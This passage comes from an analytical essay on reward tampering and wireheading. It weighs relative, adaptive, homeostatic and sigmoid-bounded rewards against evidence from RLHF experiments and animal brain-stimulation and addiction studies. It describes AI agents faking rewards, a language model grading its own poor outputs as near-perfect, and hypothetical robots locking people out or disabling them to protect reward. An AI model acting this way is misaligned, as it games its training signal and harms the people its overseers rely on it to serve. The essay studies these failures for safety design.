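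A false reward that keeps growing does not fade. If the robot raises its false score by more than one threshold step each time, the score stays above every threshold and the signal stays at its maximum. A scale based on a running average and spread does little better. Suppose the robot's average moves 1% of the way towards each new reward, and the false reward grows by 1 point at every step. The average then lags by about 100 points, and the spread over the same period is also about 100, so the rescaled reward is about 1 at every step, whereas steady rewards average 0. Faster linear growth does not increase the rescaled reward, but the robot keeps receiving it for as long as the growth continues. An animal would soon reach physical limits, but a program can keep adding to a number for a very long time.

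Meanwhile, tampering makes honest rewards count for less. Suppose the robot earns 8 points for searching the kitchen and 5 for the corridor, and splits its time equally between them. The spread is 1.5, so the 3-point difference counts as 2 units. If the robot then spends half of its time tampering for 100 points, the spread eventually rises to about 47, and the same difference counts as only 0.06. With the same 1% updates, the spread is still about 36 after 100 honest results in a row, so the robot would be slow to learn which room is better even after it had stopped tampering.

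An adaptive scale also gives the agent a new way to tamper with its signal, by influencing the distribution that sets the scale. When thresholds are placed to get the most fruit, the average signal depends on the shape of that distribution. If 90% of outcomes lie in the top tenth of the range and the rest are scattered below, Netzer's formula gives an average signal of 0.61, compared with 0.5 for a uniform distribution. Robson and colleagues prove that some extreme distributions bring the average arbitrarily close to the maximum. An agent could therefore raise its average signal by arranging an occasional disaster, without improving its ordinary results.

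A separate scale for each context might offer some protection. If the robot scaled rewards from tampering only against other rewards from tampering, a score of 100 would come to count no more than a good day of collecting cans. But with Bavard and colleagues' mixture and ω = 0.5, a false score of 100 that counts as 1 on the relative scale is still worth 50.5. Full separation would remove that advantage, but the robot would then make the same kind of mistakes as their participants, since it could no longer tell that an honest job in one building was worth more than an honest job in another.

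### Clipping and running normalisation

AI developers adopted similar methods because rewards of very different sizes make training unstable. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used one program, DQN, to learn 49 Atari games with very different scoring systems. They clipped the rewards, so that any gain of more than 1 point counted as 1 and any loss of more than 1 point counted as −1. These limits are fixed rather than adaptive, and clipping discards information. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost is worth at least 20 times as much as eating a pellet, but after clipping the two are worth the same.

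Hado van Hasselt and colleagues, also at DeepMind, introduced PopArt in 2016 as an alternative. It keeps a running average μ and spread σ of the values that a network is learning to predict, and trains the network on

(value − μ) / σ

Whenever μ and σ change, the network learns on a new scale, and PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in game points stay the same. Suppose μ is 5, σ is 1 and the network outputs 2, which stands for 5 + 2 × 1 = 7. If μ becomes 6 and σ becomes 2, the adjusted network outputs 0.5, which stands for 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7. With PopArt, the program could again learn that ghosts were worth more than pellets.

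PopArt preserves the agent's estimates of absolute value, so the agent would still prefer a false reward of a million points from tampering to any honest reward. Clipping would reduce the million to 1, the same reward as for a single can, but would not limit how often the robot could collect it. With a discount factor of 0.99, tampering for one point at every step is still worth almost ten times as much as collecting one can every ten steps. Ring and Orseau's agents also had rewards limited to between 0 and 1, and the agent that maximised reward still used the delusion box.

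The Atari studies measured game scores and gave the programs no way to alter their rewards, so they did not test tampering. Africa and Ting's experiment with models that graded themselves comes closer to doing so. Its rewards could not exceed 1, and the training method subtracted a running average of earlier rewards, yet Llama still learned to give its poor summaries nearly perfect grades. Africa and Ting did not repeat the training without the limit or without the running average, so their results cannot show whether either slowed the tampering. A direct test would give the same agent the same opportunity to tamper under clipped, normalised and unaltered rewards.

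## Satiation and saturation: when reward stops paying

Clipping limits what an agent can earn in one step, but the agent can go on collecting the clipped reward for ever. Satiation instead lowers the reward from a particular good as the need for it shrinks. The first slice of bread is worth a lot to a hungry person, the fifth is worth little, and the tenth is unpleasant.

A reward signal that stays at its maximum is saturated, so it is the same for good outcomes and better ones. Satiation does not by itself prevent saturation, because someone who has eaten enough can still enjoy a drink, a joke or a warm bed. A signal can also avoid saturation without satiation. Rayo and Becker's forager never gets full, yet she is happy only half of the time because her reference point follows her harvest.

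### Rewards that wear out

A reward can also lose its effect through repetition alone. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a light that laboratory animals will work to switch on. They work less and less as the session goes on. Satiation cannot explain the decline, because they have not eaten or drunk anything. They have habituated to the light as it became familiar.

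With food, either explanation could be right. Interrupting the meal with something unrelated, such as a noise, can help tell them apart. A noise doesn't make anyone hungrier, so if it revives interest in the same food, at least part of the decline was habituation. Lloyd and colleagues cite a finding that watching television during a meal revives interest in this way and makes people eat more.

Habituation should weaken the effect of a false reward too, but it protects least where an agent would be most likely to tamper. Weak rewards lose their effect fastest, while very intense ones may hardly lose it at all. Habituation is also largely specific to one reward and fades after a rest. Therapists already use this by varying the rewards they offer to keep patients responding, and a can-collecting robot with ten ways of faking a can could likewise rotate among them.

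### Reward as the relief of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put satiation into mathematical form. They assume that the body has a set point, an ideal level for each quantity it regulates, such as blood sugar, water and temperature. The drive D measures how far the body is from that point:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

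Here hᵢ is the present level of one quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants. The reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

To match the behaviour of animals, Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall. A meal of 2 units then has these rewards:

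| Before the meal | After the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units short of food | 8 short | 36 |
| 4 short | 2 short | 12 |
| 4 short, and 10 short of water | 2 short, and 10 short of water | 1.2 |
| 1 short | 1 too many | 0 |
| At the set point | 2 too many | −4 |

The hungrier animal gets three times as much reward from the same meal. Severe thirst removes nine-tenths of the reward for eating, which pushes the animal towards meeting its most urgent need. If the animal eats past the set point, it loses reward.

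The model also implies that the signal cannot stay at its maximum. Reward is positive only while the drive is falling, and the drive cannot fall below zero. The animal has to get hungry again before it can enjoy another meal, and the negative reward from getting hungry is as large as the positive reward the meal will bring.

### Why loops do not pay

An animal might still try to starve itself in order to enjoy eating. Take the simplest drive, the plain distance from the set point, and a discount factor of 0.9. An animal at its set point moves 5 units away, for a reward of −5, and returns one step later for a reward of 5. Because of the delay, the return is worth only 4.5:

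−5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5

An animal that starts 5 units short can get some reward from such a cycle because it begins with a meal. If it keeps alternating between eating and fasting forever, its total reward is 5 − 4.5 + 4.05 − … ≈ 2.63, which is less than the 5 it would get by eating once and staying at its set point.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that this holds for every path. The total discounted reward is

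D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and the bracket adds up the drives that follow. The animal cannot change D₀, so it earns the most by keeping later deviations small. It can never earn more than D₀ in total. If γ were 1, the second term would vanish and even a life-threatening detour would cost nothing, as long as the animal came back. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason for animals to discount the future.

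Some detours are worthwhile because they prevent a larger deviation. Alcohol lowers a rat's temperature. In a 1980 experiment, rats that received a signal before each daily injection cooled less and less over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. In the model, the rats have learned to warm up in advance.

Engineers meet loops when they use reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of the wrong form. The safe form is

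F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ gives every state a fixed score, s is the state before an action and s′ the state after it. The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses the gain on the way back. Over a whole lifetime the bonuses add up to a constant that does not depend on what the agent does. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that no other kind of bonus is sure to leave the best policy unchanged, unless the designer knows more about the task.

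Suppose the can-collecting robot earns a point for each can it picks up, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it tips out five cans and collects them again one step later, it gains 5 points, which are worth 4.5 after discounting. Now suppose the designer replaces the points with a shaping bonus whose potential is minus the number of cans on the floor. If the robot starts with a clean floor and tips out five cans, it loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in reward. Collecting them brings 5, again worth 4.5, so the robot gains nothing from the loop.

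*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions research that relates homeostatic reward to this result. If Φ is the negative of the drive D, the shaping bonus is D(before) − γD(after). Keramati and Gutkin's reward has no γ, so it is lower by (1 − γ)D(after), a small penalty for each step that ends away from the set point. Because of this penalty, their loop loses 0.5, while a loop under pure shaping has a total reward of exactly 0.

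Shaping does not remove an incentive to tamper, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. If the best policy was to edit the reward program before shaping, it still is afterward. Both results also hold only if the agent cannot change the potential or set point.

### Needs that return

In the original model, the body changes only when the animal acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent could reach its set point once and do nothing forever. They let the body drift by itself, as a real body does when it uses up food, and add fatigue that forces the agent to rest. The agent then has to keep acting to stay near its set point.

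In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal in this way. It had to control eight joints and balance two nutrients, one from red food and one from blue. The main reward was 100 times the fall in the squared distance between its nutrient levels and their set point, with small penalties for tilting and effort. The animal died if either nutrient strayed too far from the set point. Otherwise, an episode lasted 60,000 steps, or 50 simulated minutes.

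The trained agents' long-term foraging resembled that of real animals. When the available food contains too much of one nutrient and too little of another, species differ in how they compromise. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced three such patterns by changing the simulated metabolism, and could also shift the balance by changing the weight of each need. The agents learned to walk and forage from a reward that has a natural stopping point, but they could not falsify their nutrient readings.

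### When the body misjudges a meal

Digestion is slow, and an animal that waited for it would struggle to learn which action had brought the food. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain estimates the effect of a meal from its taste and smell. The reward becomes

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

where K̂ is the estimated effect. The body itself changes by the true effect, K.

This split explains an experiment in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water. Taste taught them to peck, so they learned when the water arrived in the mouth but not when a tube delivered it straight to the stomach. But when both routes supplied water, the total amount determined when they stopped drinking, because the water in the body ended the need.

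An artificial sweetener breaks this arrangement. Suppose an animal is 5 units short of energy and a sip of saccharin tastes like 5 units. With the simplest drive, the sip gives a reward of 5. The animal is still 5 units short afterwards, so the next sip gives 5 as well. At γ = 0.9, an endless series of sips gives a total discounted reward of 50, while a real meal of 5 units gives 5 in total. The proof that loops fail no longer applies, because the reward for each sip does not match a change in the body.

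Animals can correct such estimates by learning, and the body also checks food after it is swallowed. An engineer can sometimes avoid the problem by calculating reward only from the change between successive measurements of the current state. Suppose a robot's battery is 5 units low and the robot forces its gauge to read "full". It earns 5 points once, because the gauge can't rise any further. It also avoids losing points as the battery drains, so it still has a reason to tamper, and it will eventually run out of power. But it can't collect the same 5 points at every step, as the animal with the saccharin can, unless it lets the gauge fall again and loses the points it gained.

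Very palatable food causes a milder error. Keramati and Gutkin model it with a bonus T that does not depend on need:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

If the drive is the squared distance from the set point, a bonus of T for each bite of K units has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With bites of 2 units and a bonus of 12, the animal behaves as if its set point were 3 units higher. In simulation, agents with access to food with this bonus ate more and settled above the normal level.

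The animal stops eating because the squared drive gets steeper the further it goes past the set point. If the drive were plain distance, each bite past the set point would subtract 2 from the reward and add 12, so the animal would never stop. The bonus also lets the animal gain reward by going around a loop. Starting from the set point, a bite of 2 units subtracts 4 under the squared drive but adds the bonus of 12, for a net reward of 8. If the body burns off the excess in the next step, the animal earns another 4, worth 3.6 after discounting.

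### Rewarding only the unexpected

Keramati and Gutkin's model covers rewards that relieve a bodily need, and they leave social rewards and novelty to future work. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a way for almost any goal to lose its appeal once an agent has mastered it. The agent chooses its own goals and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is at the goal it has chosen. It prefers goals with a high expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the errors it will encounter:

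U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

Each error is δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ), where V̂ is the agent's estimate of value. When the agent adds up the errors, every later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel out, leaving

U = V − V̂

the true value minus the estimated value. V̂ plays the same role here as the potential in reward shaping, provided that it stays fixed or changes slowly while the agent adds up the errors.

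Suppose a robot correctly values cleaning the kitchen at 10, but values cleaning the storeroom at 2 when it is really worth 6. It chooses the storeroom, where its expected error is 4, over the kitchen, where it is 0. Once its estimate for the storeroom reaches 6, the error falls to 0 and the robot no longer prefers the storeroom. A goal that it correctly considers impossible also has an expected error of 0.

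People do something similar. Gershman cites a gambling experiment in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy participants felt. In another experiment, children told to fetch stickers walked straight to the box, while most children told to play walked along a spiral on the floor, which made the task harder to predict. These findings fit the theory but do not show that people choose goals by this formula.

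Gershman argues that an agent of this kind would find it hard to game its own reward by self-deception. If it declared every state rewarding, its estimates would catch up and the expected error would drop to zero. This argument holds as long as the reward has a ceiling, as it does when reaching a goal gives a reward of 1. Gershman also suggests extending the idea to more general reward functions, but if the agent could then raise its false reward without limit, its estimates might never catch up, just as the thresholds on an adaptive scale can fall behind a growing reward.

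The agent could also make the gap last longer by learning slowly. Suppose it repeatedly visits a goal worth 10 that it initially values at 0. The gaps over all visits add up to 100 if each visit closes 10% of the remaining gap, but to 1,000 if each visit closes only 1%.

Gershman replies that slower learning would reduce value, since a poor learner acts less well. This deters the agent only if it cares about value as well as surprise, so the reply depends on a combined objective:

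αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

An honest agent that has learned the true value ends up with αV. An agent that keeps its estimate at zero, and loses L of its true value by doing so, ends up with V − L. It gains from deceiving itself whenever L < (1 − α)V. For a goal worth 10, that means L must be below 5 when α = 0.5 and below 1 when α = 0.9.

A high α therefore helps, but it also makes the agent more like an ordinary value maximiser, with the usual incentives to tamper. L may be small in a familiar task, because an agent can follow a good routine without knowing exactly how good it is. Gershman suggests that people may differ in α, which would make some more prone to self-deception.

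Gershman's evidence on information avoidance raises a further doubt, because the formula predicts a kind of self-deception. An agent that overestimates its prospects has a negative expected error, so it gains by not finding out the truth. For instance, people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic tests.

Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. An agent cannot calculate V − V̂, because if it knew the true value it would correct its estimate. Instead, it has to predict where the true value will exceed its estimate. A can-collecting robot with α = 0 would also stop seeking cans once it became good at collecting them.

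### Bounded reward in language models

Developers have tested a reward that levels off in training from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's answers. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace its score r with

1/(1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the model as it was before this training. The formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.50, one that scores 2 points more earns 0.88, and one that scores 4 points more earns 0.98. Another 2 points then add less than 0.02. (Fu and colleagues usually average over ten reference answers, but a single one also worked well.)

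The curve is steepest at the reference point, like the happiness curve of Rayo and Becker's forager. But this reference point is fixed at the start of training, so it does not rise when the model finds an exploit. The signal saturates by design. The reward model is least reliable at very high scores, so little is lost by ignoring differences between them.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with several versions of the reward. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared Gemma's answers after training with those from before. The scores are adjusted for answer length, and 50% means no improvement.

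| Reward during training | Win rate | Average length of answers, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Adjusted by running average and spread | 0.03% | 3.5 times |
| Clipped to within one spread of the running average | 0% | 3.4 times |
| Rescaled between lowest and highest score so far | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

The clipped reward did no better than the original score, although it had limits at every step. Those limits move with the running average, so they rise when an exploit raises it. The adaptive scale based on the average and spread also failed. The two methods that succeeded keep the final reward between 0 and 1, however high the original scores get.

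The benefit varied between models. Llama3.1-8B collapsed during training with the original reward, but the sigmoid kept the model's win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward. The sigmoid did little to improve the best version of a model produced during training. It mainly gave developers more time to stop training before performance fell.

Some of this benefit probably comes from more stable learning. Many training methods use a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and large rewards make its predictions unstable. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. This fits Fu and colleagues' view that a stable critic is an important part of the explanation.

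In the experiments, the models exploited mistakes in a faulty proxy, a reward model that they could not edit. Applying a sigmoid to the reward would not stop an agent that could overwrite the result.

### Language models with a target to hold

Training a model on a reward that levels off does not guarantee that it will later recognise when it has enough of something. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two older and fairly small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models received instructions and feedback as text and chose how much to consume at each step. Each test had ten runs of 100 steps.

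Both models usually succeeded when they had to keep a single quantity near a target. With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they sometimes managed both for dozens of steps before losing control of one. In its most extreme run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second quantity at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units, and the total was almost 11,000 above the target. The first quantity stayed close to its target throughout.

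The models also failed to balance two goods with diminishing returns, where each extra unit of a good adds less value than the last. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other. If value is the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, this outcome is worth 12.0, while an even split of the same total would have been worth 12.8. If value were the total number of units, the two outcomes would be equally good. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training often just adds up different goals like this, and they suggest training on diminishing returns instead.

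*BioBlue* describes the failures as similar to those of a runaway maximiser, but also considers a simpler explanation, that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier answers. A series that rises by 5 at a time fits that explanation well. The paper gives selected examples and no overall failure rates, and the models it tested are far behind those of late 2026. It shows that a model can state a limit correctly and still fail to keep to it, but unlike Yoshida and colleagues' agents, these models were not trained on homeostatic reward.

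Animals must balance several needs to survive. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls this a basic skill of all animals but a difficult one for AI, because designers usually combine every goal into a single objective. Keramati and Gutkin's drive is also a single number, but its shape makes a large shortfall in one need hard to offset with plenty of something else.

### The pursuit of certainty

An agent with a bounded reward may still never run out of reasons to act. Suppose the can-collecting robot earns 1 point if there are at least 100 cans in its bin at the end of the day. It has counted 100 and is 99% sure of its count. More cans would not increase the reward, but a second count might raise its confidence to 99.9%, which adds 0.009 to its expected reward. A third count adds a little more. The robot could also guard the bin or disable anyone who might empty it. Each precaution adds less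 expected reward than the last, but always more than zero.

One reply is that the robot also loses points for effort. If each count loses it 0.001 points and removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the robot makes the second count and skips the third, which would add only 0.0009 points. But some precautions protect the reward every day. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a daily gain of 0.0009 points adds up to 0.09, enough to justify a penalty 90 times that of a single count. An agent that maximizes only today's reward has no such reason to protect future reward, though it may also neglect useful preparation.

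Another reply is to let the robot accept any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success, so that it doesn't have to keep improving its odds. But locking everyone out of the office also meets that threshold, so the rule permits the extreme plan without requiring it. The designer still has to make sure that the robot considers ordinary plans first or rules out harmful ones.

A bound on reward removes an agent's reason to gamble everything on a small chance of an enormous reward. Without a bound, the agent would give up a safe 100 points for a 1% chance of a million, because that chance is worth 10,000 points on average. If no outcome can be worth more than 1 point, a 1% chance of success is worth at most 0.01. The agent may still go to great lengths to protect a likely reward.

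Homeostatic reward has a similar problem, because fluctuations raise the average drive even when they cancel out. If drive is the square of the distance from the set point, a body that swings between 4 units too little and 4 too much has an average drive of 16, while one that swings by only 1 unit has an average drive of 1. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, the agent learned to prefer a place with a steady food supply to a riskier one with the same average supply. A robot whose set point is a floor without cans could likewise reduce its drive by keeping people out of the office.

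Ring and Orseau's theoretical agent illustrates the concern. Once the delusion box supplies the maximum reward, the agent's only remaining aim is to survive. Fu and colleagues' experiments do not test this concern, because their models answered one prompt at a time and could do nothing to secure future rewards.

### An agent that is never content

Dubey and colleagues' most successful agents were moderately dissatisfied, so there is a trade-off between performance and contentment. Yet an agent that never has enough reward might seem even more dangerous than one that does. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes a stronger view from Harry Klopf, a pioneer of the field, who argued in 1982 that intelligence requires the pursuit of open-ended goals and that theories based on holding a set point were too limited to explain it.

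Dissatisfaction alone does not make tampering more attractive, because a fixed aspiration lowers the rewards for honest work and tampering by the same amount. But the agent can also tamper with the aspiration itself.

An agent whose reward has no upper limit can always gain by faking a higher number, but an agent whose drive accurately tracks its needs can gain only relief from present and future needs. When those needs are all met and likely to stay met, it has almost nothing to gain from tampering. This protection fails if the agent can earn reward without meeting a need, as an animal can with saccharin or with direct brain stimulation, which does not fill it up.

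Gershman's agent gets used to a false reward and pursues it less, but it also gets used to the reward from useful work and looks for new goals that people may not have approved. A higher α would keep it working on its task, but would also keep it tampering if it had learned to do so.

Laurencon and colleagues' drifting body shows that an agent can stay active without an open-ended goal. A cleaning robot with a similar reward would start work whenever new cans appeared and would get no extra reward for collecting more cans than there were. The robot would probably discover less than an agent with Klopf's open-ended goals, and its designer would have to decide in advance what counts as enough.

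## Drugs and direct brain stimulation

An electrode in the right part of the brain can reward an animal without meeting any of its needs. The psychologist James Olds discovered this by accident when he noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot where he had last given it a brief electric shock to the brain, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the effect in rats, and *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (Bursten and Delgado, 1958) reported it in monkeys.

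Brain stimulation and addictive drugs are the clearest cases of tampering with an evolved reward signal. If reward is harder to tamper with when it is relative, adaptive or satiating, animals should lose interest in a false reward as they come to expect it, or at least stop when they have had enough.

### Rats that stimulate their own brains

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the standard experiment. A rat sits in a small box with a pedal, and each press sends a weak current through two silver wires in its brain for up to half a second. With the current off, a rat steps on the pedal by chance about 25 times in the first hour, and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on and the wires in a rewarding place, it presses at least 200 times an hour. Rates of 5,000 an hour were common near the back of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that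 helps regulate hunger and body temperature. The highest rate was 7,000 an hour, or almost two presses a second.

Electrodes could produce reward without being placed precisely. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes spread across much of the brain, stimulation was rewarding at 36 places and unpleasant at only 11.

Olds also tested whether the rats were seeking the stimulation or just repeating a movement compulsively. He put the pedal at the far end of a maze and timed their first run each day, before they had received any stimulation that day. The run took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the following days, so the rats must have remembered where to find the stimulation.

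Whether the rats had enough depended on where the electrodes were. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down. One of them pressed 1,000 times when given access for an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when given access for 24 hours.

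Bodily needs still influenced some of these false rewards. One rat pressed three times as often when it was hungry as when it was full, though only at one strength of current. A castrated rat pressed readily for a weak current while it was receiving testosterone, but ignored a current almost four times as strong when its hormone level was low. Olds concluded that the electrodes reached separate circuits for food, sex and other rewards. Satiation can therefore weaken a false reward if the electrode stimulates a circuit that satiation normally regulates, but not if the electrode is elsewhere.

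Brain stimulation could motivate rats more strongly than food. In one test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to reach another lever for more. Well-fed rats endured much more painful shocks for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press for either food or stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much time on stimulation that they starved. Because the rats could eat only during that hour, the experiment shows that they failed to ration scarce time, not that rats generally stop eating when they can stimulate their brains.

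The rats could have become fully used to the stimulation and still preferred it, like agents with Dubey and colleagues' formula. Their steady pressing therefore does not show that each shock felt as good as the first.

### Mice that accept punishment

An electrode excites every cell near its tip. Optogenetics is more selective. Experimenters make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on through an optical fibre. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, let mice press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons. Mice pressing for food slow down as they fill up, but these mice did not slow down as they received more stimulation. When the experimenters changed the number of presses per stimulation, the mice adjusted their pace, which suggests they were trying to keep the rate of stimulation steady,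 perhaps at a level they preferred.

In work published in 2015 and 2018, Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues tested whether mice would keep stimulating their own dopamine neurons when doing so also brought electric shocks to the feet. Roughly 60% did, and the others largely stopped.

*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* reports a similar split. In one-hour tests on three days, every third stimulation came with a shock. Some mice quickly cut back, while others carried on. Both groups had worked about equally hard in a separate test that kept raising the number of responses required for each stimulation, so how hard a mouse worked for the false reward did not predict whether it would accept shocks to get it.

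Fewer animals kept seeking cocaine despite shocks. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, mice could press for intravenous cocaine, and every third dose came with a shock of the same strength. Eight of the 35 mice (23%) persisted, and the other 27 cut back. The experiments differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that more direct tampering is harder to resist.

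### The human cases

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into patients' brains in the 1950s. In 1972 Charles Moan and Heath described a man, known as B-19, who pressed a button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, notes that the stimulation Heath's patients sought most was not always the kind they rated most pleasant.

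In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had a stimulator in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. It also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she used it all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged others to limit her access, then demanded the device back soon afterwards.

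These reports show that people can behave somewhat like Olds's rats, but they give little evidence of how often it would happen. The patients were few and already ill, there were no comparison groups, and doctors are more likely to publish a dramatic case than an uneventful one. In his study of B-19, Heath was also trying to change a gay man's sexual orientation, and he had an interest in describing the treatment as powerful.

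### An error that learning cannot cancel

Millions of people have tampered with their reward signals by taking drugs. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) proposes an explanation of why expecting the drug does not protect them. It treats the activity of dopamine neurons as a prediction error, which disappears once an animal has learned to expect food. Cocaine, however, raises dopamine directly by blocking its removal from the gaps between neurons, no matter how well the animal predicted the dose.

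Redish therefore changes the usual prediction error to

δ = max(γᵈ(R + V′) − V + D, D)

Here R is the ordinary reward from the drug, V is the value of the present state, V′ is the value of the next state, d is the delay, and D is the extra dopamine that the drug produces. Because of the second term inside the brackets, the error can never be less than D.

Suppose that a drug brings an ordinary reward of 1, that D is 0.025, and that the learning rate is 0.1. This example ignores discounting and later rewards. At first the animal learns about the drug much as it would about food, and the drug's value climbs to about 1. Food's value would stop there, but the drug's value keeps rising by 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 with every dose, so it reaches 2 after another 400 doses and 3 after 400 more.

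This result depends on the floor. If the drug only added 0.025 to the error, the value would settle at 1.025, where the animal's disappointment cancels the added dopamine. Redish assumes that disappointment cannot cancel the drug's effect, because the drug acts after the brain has subtracted its expectation. Relative reward does not protect against tampering after that subtraction. The corresponding attack on a can-collecting robot would change the number that updates its estimates without changing its reward.

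The model explains some familiar features of addiction. In Redish's simulations, agents chose the drug more often as they gained experience with it, but they could still choose an alternative reward if it was large enough. This fits the partial success of treatments that give drug users vouchers for abstaining. Raising the price reduced the agents' drug use, but only about half as much as it reduced their consumption of natural rewards.

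Redish did not believe that the value of a drug grows forever. In another simulation, each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, so after 100 doses it had 37% of its original effect. The values then stayed finite, and the agents behaved similarly.

### Testing the model

Blocking experiments, which psychologists already used, can test whether a drug produces a prediction error that never disappears. An animal first learns that a tone predicts food, and then gets the same food after the tone and a light are presented together. It normally learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* explains that dopamine neurons match this behavior. They do not react when no reward follows the blocked stimulus (here, the light), but they do react if a reward arrives. If a drug replaces the food and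 always produces a positive error, the light should gain value even though the tone already predicts the drug.

In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues ran this test with cocaine, and the prediction failed. Rats that had already learned about a tone did not learn to value the light.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argue that cocaine was the wrong drug to test because it slows the removal of dopamine and can inhibit the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine increases the brief bursts that carry the error. They repeated the experiment with food and nicotine in 134 rats. Afterwards, the rats could press one lever that switched on the second cue or another that did nothing. A rat that placed no value on the cue would press both levers equally often.

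Among the rats that received food, those that had not learned about an earlier cue made 69% of their presses on the lever for the second cue, compared with 59% for those that had, which is ordinary blocking. With nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%, so there was no sign of blocking. But 55% is not reliably different from chance, and even the nicotine rats that had not learned about an earlier cue had apparently learned little about the second. If so, the experiment could not have detected blocking with nicotine.

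Jaffe and colleagues found clearer support among the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 74% of their presses for the second cue. Redish's 2021 review treats this as evidence that the model describes a vulnerable minority. But the group was small and was selected after the fact for heavy pressing, so the result is more a reason to run a larger experiment than a confirmation of the model.

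Other predictions of Redish's model have had mixed results. Redish expected two surges of dopamine in an experienced user, one at the cue and one at the drug. Experimenters found both, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Katherine Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In Redish's model, every dose should still have raised the remaining lever's value, but Redish acknowledges that the results did not fit.

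Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, tested the central claim that drug cues gain value without limit. If they do, they should come to excite dopamine neurons more than any sugar cue. The researchers trained rats to associate one tone with sugar water, another with the fast-acting opioid remifentanil and a third with nothing, then recorded from the same neurons during all three tones. The 21 neurons responded equally to the drug and sugar tones, although the rats worked harder for the drug than for the sugar in a separate test.

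Opioids had still changed the neurons, which responded more strongly to the sugar cue, and even to the meaningless tone, in rats that had received the drug than in rats that hadn't. So the drug seems to have amplified responses to cues in general. Remifentanil raised the neurons' activity over tens of seconds, while Redish's model assumes a brief surge, so a faster drug might produce a different result.

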